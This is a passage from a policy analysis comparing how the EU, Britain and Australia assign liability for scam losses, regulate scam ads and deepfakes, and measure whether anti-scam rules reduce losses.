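One change in the Regulation will leave some victims worse off. In *Tukowiecka*, a Polish woman selling something online followed a fake link and entered her login details on a copy of her bank's website, and a thief took about €700. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) explains that, under current law, a bank must refund such an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day even if it considers the customer grossly negligent, though it can sue for the money afterwards. The Regulation will instead let a bank with justified suspicions of gross negligence withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates.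 The bank can then refuse to pay, and the customer would have to challenge the decision.

### Claims against platforms

Under the November 2025 deal, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it will also be liable to payment firms that have refunded the victims, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants PSPs and Online Platforms to Cover Fraud Losses*.

The claim belongs to the bank, not the victim. If the victim has no right to a refund, the bank has nothing to recover, and the platform pays nothing under this rule even if it ignored repeated reports. The platform's liability for a fake investment ad may therefore depend on whether the scammer later impersonated a bank or whether a bank's controls failed.

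The bank must also show that the platform knew about the content. The Regulation will require banks to report fraudulent content to platforms without undue delay, so a report from the first victim's bank could help the banks of later victims prove this. But scammers can repost an ad from a new account with a different picture, and the platform may argue that nobody reported that version. Australia's draft code goes further by requiring platforms to block material similar to a confirmed scam.

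Very large platforms and search engines will also have to ask advertisers of regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, and refuse those who don't provide it. They must make "best efforts" to check the proof before the ads run, but only if automated tools can do so proportionately. The advertiser alone is responsible for the proof's accuracy, so a scammer who copies a real firm's authorisation number could still advertise. Australia's draft code would require the platform to confirm that the person placing the ad represents the firm.

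Phone companies will have to take measures against faked numbers, and they and very large platforms must open dedicated communication channels with payment firms. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that these cooperation duties are still weaker and less systematic than the duties on payment firms. That criticism seems fair, because a bank can lose the full amount of a payment it should have stopped, while a platform that never receives a report faces no claim.

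### Joan's $80,000 under the new rules

Joan, the retiree in the invented Australian case, saw a deepfake ad for an investment fund and later sent $80,000 from Bank A to a mule account at Bank B. The table assumes that the Regulation already applies, both accounts are in the EU and nobody can recover the money from the scammers. It also assumes that Joan reported the scam promptly and was not grossly negligent.

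| What happened | Who bears the loss |
| --- | --- |
| The caller claimed to represent the fund, and both banks met their duties | Joan |
| The same caller, but Bank A had justified reasons to suspect fraud and let the payment through | Bank A |
| The same caller, but Bank B had clear and incontrovertible reasons to suspect fraud and released the money | Probably Bank B |
| The caller posed as Bank A, using a number that appeared to be the bank's | Bank A |
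| The caller posed as Bank A, and the platform had ignored a report about the ad | Bank A at first, then the platform if Bank A's claim succeeds |

The first and fourth outcomes differ only in who the caller pretended to be. Joan could see the same ad, believe the same promises and send the same amount to the same account in both cases, but get a full refund in one and no refund in the other. In Britain, she would normally be refunded in both, less any excess.

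In Australia, AFCA could make the platform share Joan's loss directly if it had sold the ad without checking the advertiser's licence. Under the Regulation, the platform would owe nothing in the first case, and in the last case Bank A could claim from it only because someone had reported the ad.

In Australia and Britain, a good warning can help a bank resist a claim, but in the EU Joan could argue that a warning about this particular payment shows that Bank A already suspected fraud and should have suspended the payment. Bank A could reply that it sends the same warning with every large first payment, so the warning would show only that the payment was unusual.

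Bank B is better off than it would be under the British rule, because Article 59 does not require the receiving bank to contribute to the refund. The British banks with the worst records on mule accounts improved considerably after they became liable, so the EU may be leaving out one of the more useful features of the British system.

### Scam advertisements under the Digital Services Act

The new Regulation adds to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. Under the DSA, a platform is generally not liable for illegal content until it knows the content is there, but must then act quickly. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess their services' risks every year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

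These large platforms must keep a public archive of the ads they show, which can reveal ads that Facebook shows only to selected users. The Payment Services Regulation will require the archive to identify ads for regulated financial services, although a scammer who hides the nature of the product may avoid being labelled.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive ads that users saw billions of times. The Commission criticises Meta for not properly assessing tactics that scammers used repeatedly. These include AI-generated ads in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment, which is almost exactly how Joan's scam began.

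The Commission also found that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. The risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, make it easier to report many ads at once, train its human reviewers and exchange warnings with banks.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or roughly US$10 billion based on 2024 revenue. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this preliminary stage.

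The Commission's case is nevertheless simpler than the ACCC's lawsuit over 245 celebrity ads. The Commission has to show that Meta's risk assessments and safeguards were inadequate, but not that Meta itself misled anyone.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). This could affect banks' claims against platforms, because a platform is less likely to have the knowledge that makes it liable if people cannot easily report a scam. This part of the DSA needs firm enforcement before the new refund rules start, so that platforms do not benefit from confusing reporting forms.

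As in Britain, the fines do not go to victims, and Joan could not bring the equivalent of an AFCA complaint against the platform. The DSA lets users sue for losses caused by a platform's breach, but she would have to prove that better safeguards would have stopped the ad she saw.

### The AI Act's rules on deepfakes

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. A business or public body that uses AI to create a deepfake must tell viewers or listeners that AI generated or altered it. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic fakes of places, objects and events as well as people, so it would include a fake video of a fire at a real bank branch.

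Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July, gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. It also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The maximum fine for breaking the labelling rules is generally the greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover.

The disclosure duty does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A student who makes a fake video of a teacher dancing drunk would not have to label it, but a political party that publishes a deepfake of an opponent would. Satire and other obviously creative works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. The EU duty is less restrictive than South Australia's election law, which requires the consent of the person shown as well as a label.

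Scammers will not label their own ads. The duty on suppliers is more useful against them, because a scammer who uses a mainstream video generator may leave a mark that an advertising platform can detect. The AI Act does not require platforms to search for these marks, although the DSA lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that a very large platform may need to take. Searching for marks will also miss scammers who use an open model with the watermark switched off.

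The Omnibus also added the ban on nudify apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the deal negotiators announced in May, a company may not market a system without reasonable safeguards against such material, even if it designed the system for other purposes. The ban could therefore cover a general chatbot such as Grok, which Australia's new notices against nudify services would almost certainly miss. The maximum fine is generally the greater of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover.

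The ban applies to suppliers and professional users, so punishing someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague at home is a matter for criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publicly share a sexual deepfake without consent if it is likely to cause serious harm. Member states may also punish someone who makes such an image but never shares it, which is already a crime in England and Wales, but the directive does not require this.

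### Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU compared

| | Australia | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers payment for an authorised scam | A business breached an SPF duty and contributed to the loss | A scammer deceived the customer into making a payment that the refund rule covers; no breach is necessary | The scammer posed as the consumer's own bank, or a bank failed in its duties on name checks or suspicious payments |
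| Who pays | The businesses in breach, in equal shares under Treasury's proposal | The victim's bank and the receiving bank, half each | Usually the victim's bank; in some cases the receiving bank bears the loss |
| Platform liability | May owe the victim compensation for an SPF breach; also faces penalties | Contributes nothing to refunds; faces fines under the Online Safety Act | May owe a bank that refunded the victim, if the platform knew about the content and left it up; also faces DSA fines |
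| Deepfake labelling | Voluntary at federal level; South Australia has rules for election ads | No general duty | Suppliers must mark AI output, and professional users must disclose deepfakes |
| Start of scam liability | 31 March 2027 for most duties | 7 October 2024 for bank refunds | Probably late 2028, with the name-check rules in 2029 |
| Start of labelling duties | No federal date | None | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older AI systems |

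## Whether the obligations have reduced losses

Australians reported losing about a third less to scams in 2024 than in 2022. The Scams Prevention Framework cannot explain the fall, because Parliament did not pass it until 2025 and most of its duties have yet to start. Other measures began earlier and may have helped.

| Year | Reported losses | Measures that began around then |
| --- | --- | --- |
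| 2021 | $1.8 billion | Binding code on scam calls (December 2020) |
| 2022 | $3.1 billion | Code extended to scam texts (July) |
| 2023 | $2.7 billion | National Anti-Scam Centre (July), first joint taskforce (August), banks' Scam-Safe Accord (November) |
| 2024 | $2.03 billion | Automatic referral of investment scam reports to ASIC (March) |
| 2025 | $2.18 billion | Name checks on bank payments, taskforces on job and romance scams |

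The National Anti-Scam Centre points out that losses in 2025 were still 29.7% below the 2022 peak.

### How the Centre calculates the total

The National Anti-Scam Centre combines data from five sources. Scamwatch collects reports from the public, and ReportCyber collects reports made to police. The Australian Financial Crimes Exchange (AFCX), a company the major banks formed, passes on what its members record. The other two are ASIC and IDCARE, a charity that helps victims of scams and identity theft.

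| Source | 2024 losses ($ million) | 2025 losses ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scamwatch | 318.8 | 334.8 |
| ReportCyber | 734.2 | 774.2 |
| AFCX | 812.3 | 842.3 |
| IDCARE | 513.6 | 535.8 |
| ASIC | 93.4 | 135.0 |
| Duplicates removed | −445.6 | −438.1 |
| Total | 2,026.7 | 2,184.0 |

A victim may report the same loss to a bank, the police and Scamwatch. The Centre looks for duplicates between Scamwatch and ReportCyber by matching both name and amount. It also removes cases that another contributor referred to IDCARE. AFCX's data does not identify customers, so some losses probably still appear in both the AFCX and ReportCyber figures.

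Changes in the data may explain almost half of the 2025 increase. ASIC's figure rose by $41.6 million, which the Centre suggests may be due to a simpler reporting form and one large case in which many overseas victims lodged separate reports. AFCX also stopped disclosing which banks contribute, which made duplicates harder to find. The Centre removed 18% of the combined losses as duplicates in 2024 but 16.7% in 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have removed about $34 million more in 2025. Together, these two changes total about $76 million of the $157 million increase, so the underlying rise may have been small.

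AFCX's secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether more people are losing money. Reports with a loss rose from about 235,000 to 275,000 across the four sources that count them, before duplicates were removed, and AFCX accounted for 90% of the increase. Either more customers of its members lost money or more banks sent it data.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics avoids this problem by surveying the public. It estimates that 596,600 people experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. Phishing accounted for roughly half of the fall. These estimates are better evidence of the number of victims than the reports are, but they do not show whether losses fell, because a few very large scams can cost more than thousands of small ones.

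About 71% of survey respondents who experienced a scam reported it to an authority or were contacted by one. The Centre does not increase its total to account for the rest. It reasons that many of them lost little or nothing, so full reporting would not raise the total by 30%, though shame may keep some people from reporting large romance scam losses.

Estimating the missing losses from a survey can produce unstable results. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) reports that New Zealand's estimate fell to NZ$503.5 million from NZ$3 billion a year earlier. The researchers had changed their method, and the new figure relied on 90 survey answers. The share of adults who encountered a scam barely changed.

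The Australian total also includes some money that victims later got back, because AFCX does not subtract recoveries. Compensation under the SPF could therefore leave victims much better off without reducing the recorded losses.

### Losses in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, losses reported to Scamwatch were $76.7 million, 17% lower than a year earlier. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* reports that ReportCyber losses also fell, to $187.7 million. Combined losses were $248.3 million after duplicate reports were removed. The Centre understood that bank reports showed a similar decline, but it warned against concluding too much from one quarter.

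Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* reports ReportCyber losses of $397.5 million for the first half of 2026, which means losses were about 12% higher in the second quarter than in the first. Scamwatch losses for the half were $156.6 million, about 10% below the National Anti-Scam Centre's (2025) corrected figure of $173.8 million for the first half of 2025. They were still lower in August, at $186.9 million for the year to date, compared with almost $210 million at the same point in 2025 (Michael West Media's *Fast-evolving online scams fleece millions from Aussies* (2026)).

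Scamwatch accounts for only about an eighth of the losses recorded across the five sources, so a fall in its figures does not show that national losses fell. Information Age reports that combined Scamwatch and ReportCyber losses rose by 1% on the previous period, to $554.1 million, but this total counts some losses twice. If duplicates were as common as in the first quarter, the total without them was about $520 million.

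Losses in Singapore fell faster. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports a drop from over S$500 million a year earlier to S$410.6 million. The Singapore Police Force credits the government, industry and the community for the decline in its *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Singapore has its own anti-scam measures, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened in Australia without Australia's measures. But a shared cause, such as police raids on scam centres in South-East Asia, might explain part of the decline in each country.

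### How much of the loss involves AI

The Centre does not attribute any of the $2.18 billion to AI. Scamwatch publishes losses by scam type, contact method and payment method, none of which shows whether the scammer used AI.

Asking victims whether a scam used AI would not solve the problem. Listeners in the voice-clone experiments accepted most clones as real, and many victims of a cloned voice would therefore answer "no". Victims also cannot know whether the scammer used a chatbot to translate messages or draft replies.

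Figures from outside government are no more useful. Information Age cites an analyst's claim that AI deepfake scams increased by 2,000% in three years. That could mean a rise from 10 cases to 210 or from 10,000 to 210,000, and it doesn't measure how much money people lost.

The answer also depends on what counts as an AI loss. If it means any loss in which the scammer used AI, the share could be very high for romance-baiting, because every insider Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 used ChatGPT. The share is probably much lower if it means a loss that would not have happened without AI, because similar operations took large sums before these tools existed. Australia's losses peaked in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. Losses then fell, though AI may have kept them higher than they would otherwise have been.

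Investigators could make a better estimate by taking a random sample of reported losses and, where possible, examining the advertisements, call recordings and chat logs from those scams. Computers seized from scammers could reveal uses of AI that victims never saw.

### What could explain the fall to 2024

Telecommunications companies began blocking scam calls under a binding code in December 2020, but total losses still rose from $1.8 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2022. The code may have prevented an even larger rise, but blocking calls was not enough by itself to reduce losses. The code's extension to texts in July 2022 better fits the timing of the later fall in losses, but scams that began with a text made up only about 4% of Scamwatch losses in 2024. Unless that share was far larger in 2022, blocking texts cannot account for much of a fall of more than $1 billion.

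Banks' voluntary measures could have had a larger effect, because banks can stop a payment however the scam began. But banks announced the Scam-Safe Accord only in November 2023, so it cannot explain most of that year's decline. Name checks came too late to explain the fall in losses up to 2024, because banks were still introducing them in 2025. By the end of that year, 82% of customer-owned banks had done so.

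The best evidence that banks' controls reduce losses comes from remote access scams, in which scammers persuade people to hand over control of their computers. Recorded losses from these scams fell by 34% in 2025, to $69.9 million. Checks on devices and typing habits, like those that HSBC was slow to extend, are well suited to catching an intruder in an account. AFCX supplied most of the data, so a change in its membership could have affected the figure, but Scamwatch's separate figures show a similar fall of 37%. The Centre suggests that banks and telecommunications companies may both deserve credit.

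The fall in investment scam losses in 2025, from $945.0 million to $837.7 million, is harder to interpret because some investment scams may have been recorded as "other". Losses in that group, which covers scams outside the five largest categories, rose by $290 million that year, and more than half of the losses AFCX reported were in it.

Information Age reports that scam losses among Bankwest's customers fell by 43% in the 2026 financial year. The figure covers only one bank and a period after the national decline, and a bank whose losses rose would have had little reason to publicise them.

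The ANAO notes that the Centre listed report fatigue and better-disguised scams among the possible reasons for fewer reports in 2024. These could explain some of the fall in recorded losses, but probably not most of it, because someone who has lost $200,000 has a strong reason to tell a bank, if only to try to get it back. Changes in which banks contributed data could have had a larger effect.

On this evidence, banks' voluntary controls probably contributed to the fall between 2023 and 2024, but nobody can say by how much.

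### What the taskforces achieved

The National Anti-Scam Centre's first taskforce, or fusion cell, began working on investment scams in August 2023, so it could have contributed to the lower losses in 2024. The main evidence for this is the timing, but the banks were making their own changes in the same months.

The job scam taskforce finished in May 2025. Its members removed more than 29,000 scam social media accounts and 1,850 fake job advertisements. Yet job scam losses reported to Scamwatch rose by 81.5% that year, to $24.8 million. Monthly reports peaked in June and then declined until December. The taskforce may have caused some of that decline, but a sudden surge can also subside without intervention. The taskforce's publicity may also have caused some of the earlier increase by encouraging victims to report.

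The romance scam taskforce referred 1,004 suspected scam transactions and 168 cryptocurrency wallets for investigation or blocking. Its information-sharing arrangements may be more useful in the long run, because they cover suspicious transactions before the victim's money is gone. Recorded romance scam losses fell by 10.8% in 2025, but relationship scam losses reported to Scamwatch increased again in the first quarter of 2026, to $7.5 million.

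A referral protects someone only if the company that receives it acts before the next payment. The taskforces' results would be more useful if they included how many referred transactions banks stopped, how much money was involved and whether the customers later paid the scammer another way.

The Centre estimates that its website takedown service prevented $89.4 million of losses in 2025, or about $12,000 for each site removed, based on the average loss per reported website. The estimate assumes that every removed site would have taken an average amount and that the scammers did not replace it. Because replica sites are so cheap to make, the real saving was probably much smaller.

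Warnings to individual victims would be easier to evaluate. After a raid on a call centre in Manila, the Centre contacted more than 5,000 Australians whose details police had found there. It could check how many of them reported a payment made after the warning.

### Texts, online contact and displacement

In 2025, reports of scam texts, which are subject to binding rules, fell sharply. Losses reported to Scamwatch from scams that began online, where platforms have only a voluntary code, rose by almost 22%. At first sight, this suggests that only binding rules work.

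The losses do not support such a simple conclusion, because losses from texts also rose. Scamwatch losses from calls fell by about $35 million between 2024 and 2025, but losses from texts and online contact together rose by almost as much. Total losses from all three were $251.3 million in 2024 and $249.0 million in 2025.

Displacement, where scammers switch methods because a rule has made one harder, would produce this pattern. It makes a rule for one sector look more effective than it is. For example, if calls and online contact each cause $100 million of losses, a new rule might reduce losses from calls to $70 million while scammers recover $20 million by moving online. The phone regulator would see a saving of $30 million, although victims' total losses would fall by only $10 million. Treating online contact as an unaffected comparison would make the error worse, because it would put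 the saving at $50 million, five times the real figure.

The 2025 figures do not prove that scams moved from the phone to online. Job scams that began online took more than $19 million, but much of that may have been new activity unrelated to phone rules. Remote access scams often depend on a call, so some of the decline in phone losses may have been a real reduction. The Centre could test for displacement by checking whether the kinds of scam that declined on the phone grew online among people of similar ages.

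Scammers may also be changing how they take money. In 2025, cryptocurrency overtook bank transfers as the payment method with the highest Scamwatch losses, at $121.3 million compared with $118.1 million. NT Consumer Affairs' *Scammers use pressure, trust and familiar situations* reports losses of more than $50 million through each method in the first half of 2026. Many victims buy cryptocurrency with money from a bank account, so banks still have a chance to intervene. But a bank that blocks transfers to mule accounts could report good results while its customers lose the same amount through cryptocurrency exchanges.

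The SPF should displace fewer losses than a rule for phone companies alone, because it covers three sectors. Any losses it does displace will probably show up on dating apps, small messaging services and cryptocurrency exchanges.

### British losses before and after October 2024

Britain's refund rule has been in force long enough to produce some evidence, but the two main sources disagree about whether losses fell.

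UK Finance recorded losses from authorised payment scams of £459.7 million in 2023 and £450.7 million in 2024, so losses were falling slightly before the rule could have had much effect. It then recorded year-on-year increases of 12% in the first half of 2025 and 22% in the first half of 2026.

Frontier Economics, by contrast, estimated that losses fell in the rule's first year, and the Payment Systems Regulator put the reduction at £73 million. The figures may differ partly because UK Finance also counts payments to overseas accounts. The refund rule does not cover these payments, so some scammers may have moved to them. Frontier may also have missed scams that victims reported late.

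Even on Frontier's figures, most of the benefit to victims came from higher refunds rather than fewer scams. Suppose scammers took £100 before the rule, when banks refunded 54% of losses. Victims lost £46. The total refund bill has barely changed, so if the same £54 is now 65% of losses, scammers take about £83 and victims lose £29. Victims are £17 better off, with about £11 coming from the higher refund rate and £6 from the fall in scams.

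An Australian minister could cite a similar improvement for victims under the SPF even if scammers were stealing as much as before. Treasury will therefore need to report the amount stolen separately from the amount victims never recover.

### How Treasury could measure the SPF's effect

The SPF's statutory review is due three years after the first code, so its results are unlikely before 2030. Treasury intends to develop an evaluation framework for it, and the Australian Centre for Evaluation, part of Treasury, has offered to help.

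Treasury defines success in reducing scam harm as "a sustained reduction in number and size of reported scam losses". The SPF could fail by this measure even if scammers took less money, because reported losses could still rise. Victims who may be entitled to compensation have a new reason to report, and companies will have to send more intelligence to the ACCC once the reporting rules begin.

Treasury estimated that the SPF would break even if losses fell by 4.6%, or about $124 million a year, from their 2023 level. By 2025, losses had already fallen by about $500 million, so the SPF would appear to have broken even before most of its duties began.

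The baseline should therefore include the two years before 31 March 2027, with data from the same banks throughout. But companies have known since early 2025 that the duties were coming and may have improved their controls early. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss any losses the SPF prevented in this way.

All three sectors start on the same day across the country, so there will be no similar group of Australians without the SPF's protection. The best alternative may be to compare banks according to how much the code makes them change. Some already have most of the required controls, while others will have to add many. If the code works, customers' losses should fall further at the second group of banks than at the first. This comparison would need three safeguards:

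- Treasury should rank the banks by their existing controls before the code starts, and not by their recent losses, because unusually high losses tend to fall anyway.
- The figures should cover everything a bank's customers lose, including through cryptocurrency, cash and accounts elsewhere, so that displacement does not look like success.
- Several years of earlier data should show whether losses at the two groups were already moving differently.

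The regulators would have to collect much of this, because companies need not routinely report how they measure up against their own targets.

The comparison would show whether the banking code as a whole reduces losses, but not which of its duties do so. Randomised trials could test that. For example, a bank could randomly assign similar high-risk payments to either an overnight hold or a phone call, then compare how much each group of customers lost over the next six months. Every customer in the trial would get some protection, and the bank could also record how many legitimate payments each method delayed.

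Platforms are harder to evaluate because so few are large enough for the SPF to cover. Independent testers could submit a fixed set of imitation scam ads every month, starting before March 2027, and record how many each platform approves. The testers would have to withdraw the ads before anyone saw them. This would measure the platforms' checks directly, without waiting for victims to report.

If the government later extends the SPF to cryptocurrency exchanges or superannuation funds, it could stagger the start dates. Researchers could then compare losses among customers of the businesses that start first with losses among customers of those that start later. But some customers would wait longer for protection, so the gap should be months rather than years.

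The Bureau of Statistics' survey would provide an outside check on reported losses, because it does not depend on victims reporting scams. It would be most useful if it had a sample large enough to estimate losses reliably and included questions about how the scammer made contact and how much money the victim recovered.

### Counting deepfake abuse

Complaints to the eSafety Commissioner show what kinds of help people need and which services they name most often. They are a poor measure of how much abuse occurs, as the small number of complaints about Grok showed.

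An increase in complaints could mean more abuse, greater awareness of eSafety or more confidence that complaining will work. The new law could itself increase awareness and confidence, so a rise in complaints after it takes effect would not mean that it had failed.

Removal counts can also misstate how much harm was prevented. If eSafety gets one victim's image removed from ten websites, that counts as ten removals. The closure of a whole website such as MrDeepFakes might add little to the count. A platform that stops its image generator from undressing people may prevent thousands of images and have nothing to remove. The most effective measures may therefore reduce the number of removals.

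Some sexual extortion cases may also not fit clearly into one set of statistics. The National Anti-Scam Centre counts sexual extortion as a scam if the offender only pretends to have intimate images, and as image-based abuse if the images exist. An offender who uses a nudify app has an image, but it is fake, so Scamwatch and eSafety could both count the same victim or classify similar cases differently.

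For someone whose image is online, how quickly it is removed after a complaint and whether it reappears matter more than the total number of removals. eSafety could publish both measures. A regular anonymous survey could estimate how many people know they have been targeted, and testers could use photos of consenting adults to check whether popular AI tools still produce fake nudes. If eSafety began this work now, it would have about a year of results from before the digital duty of care starts in late 2027 to compare with later results.
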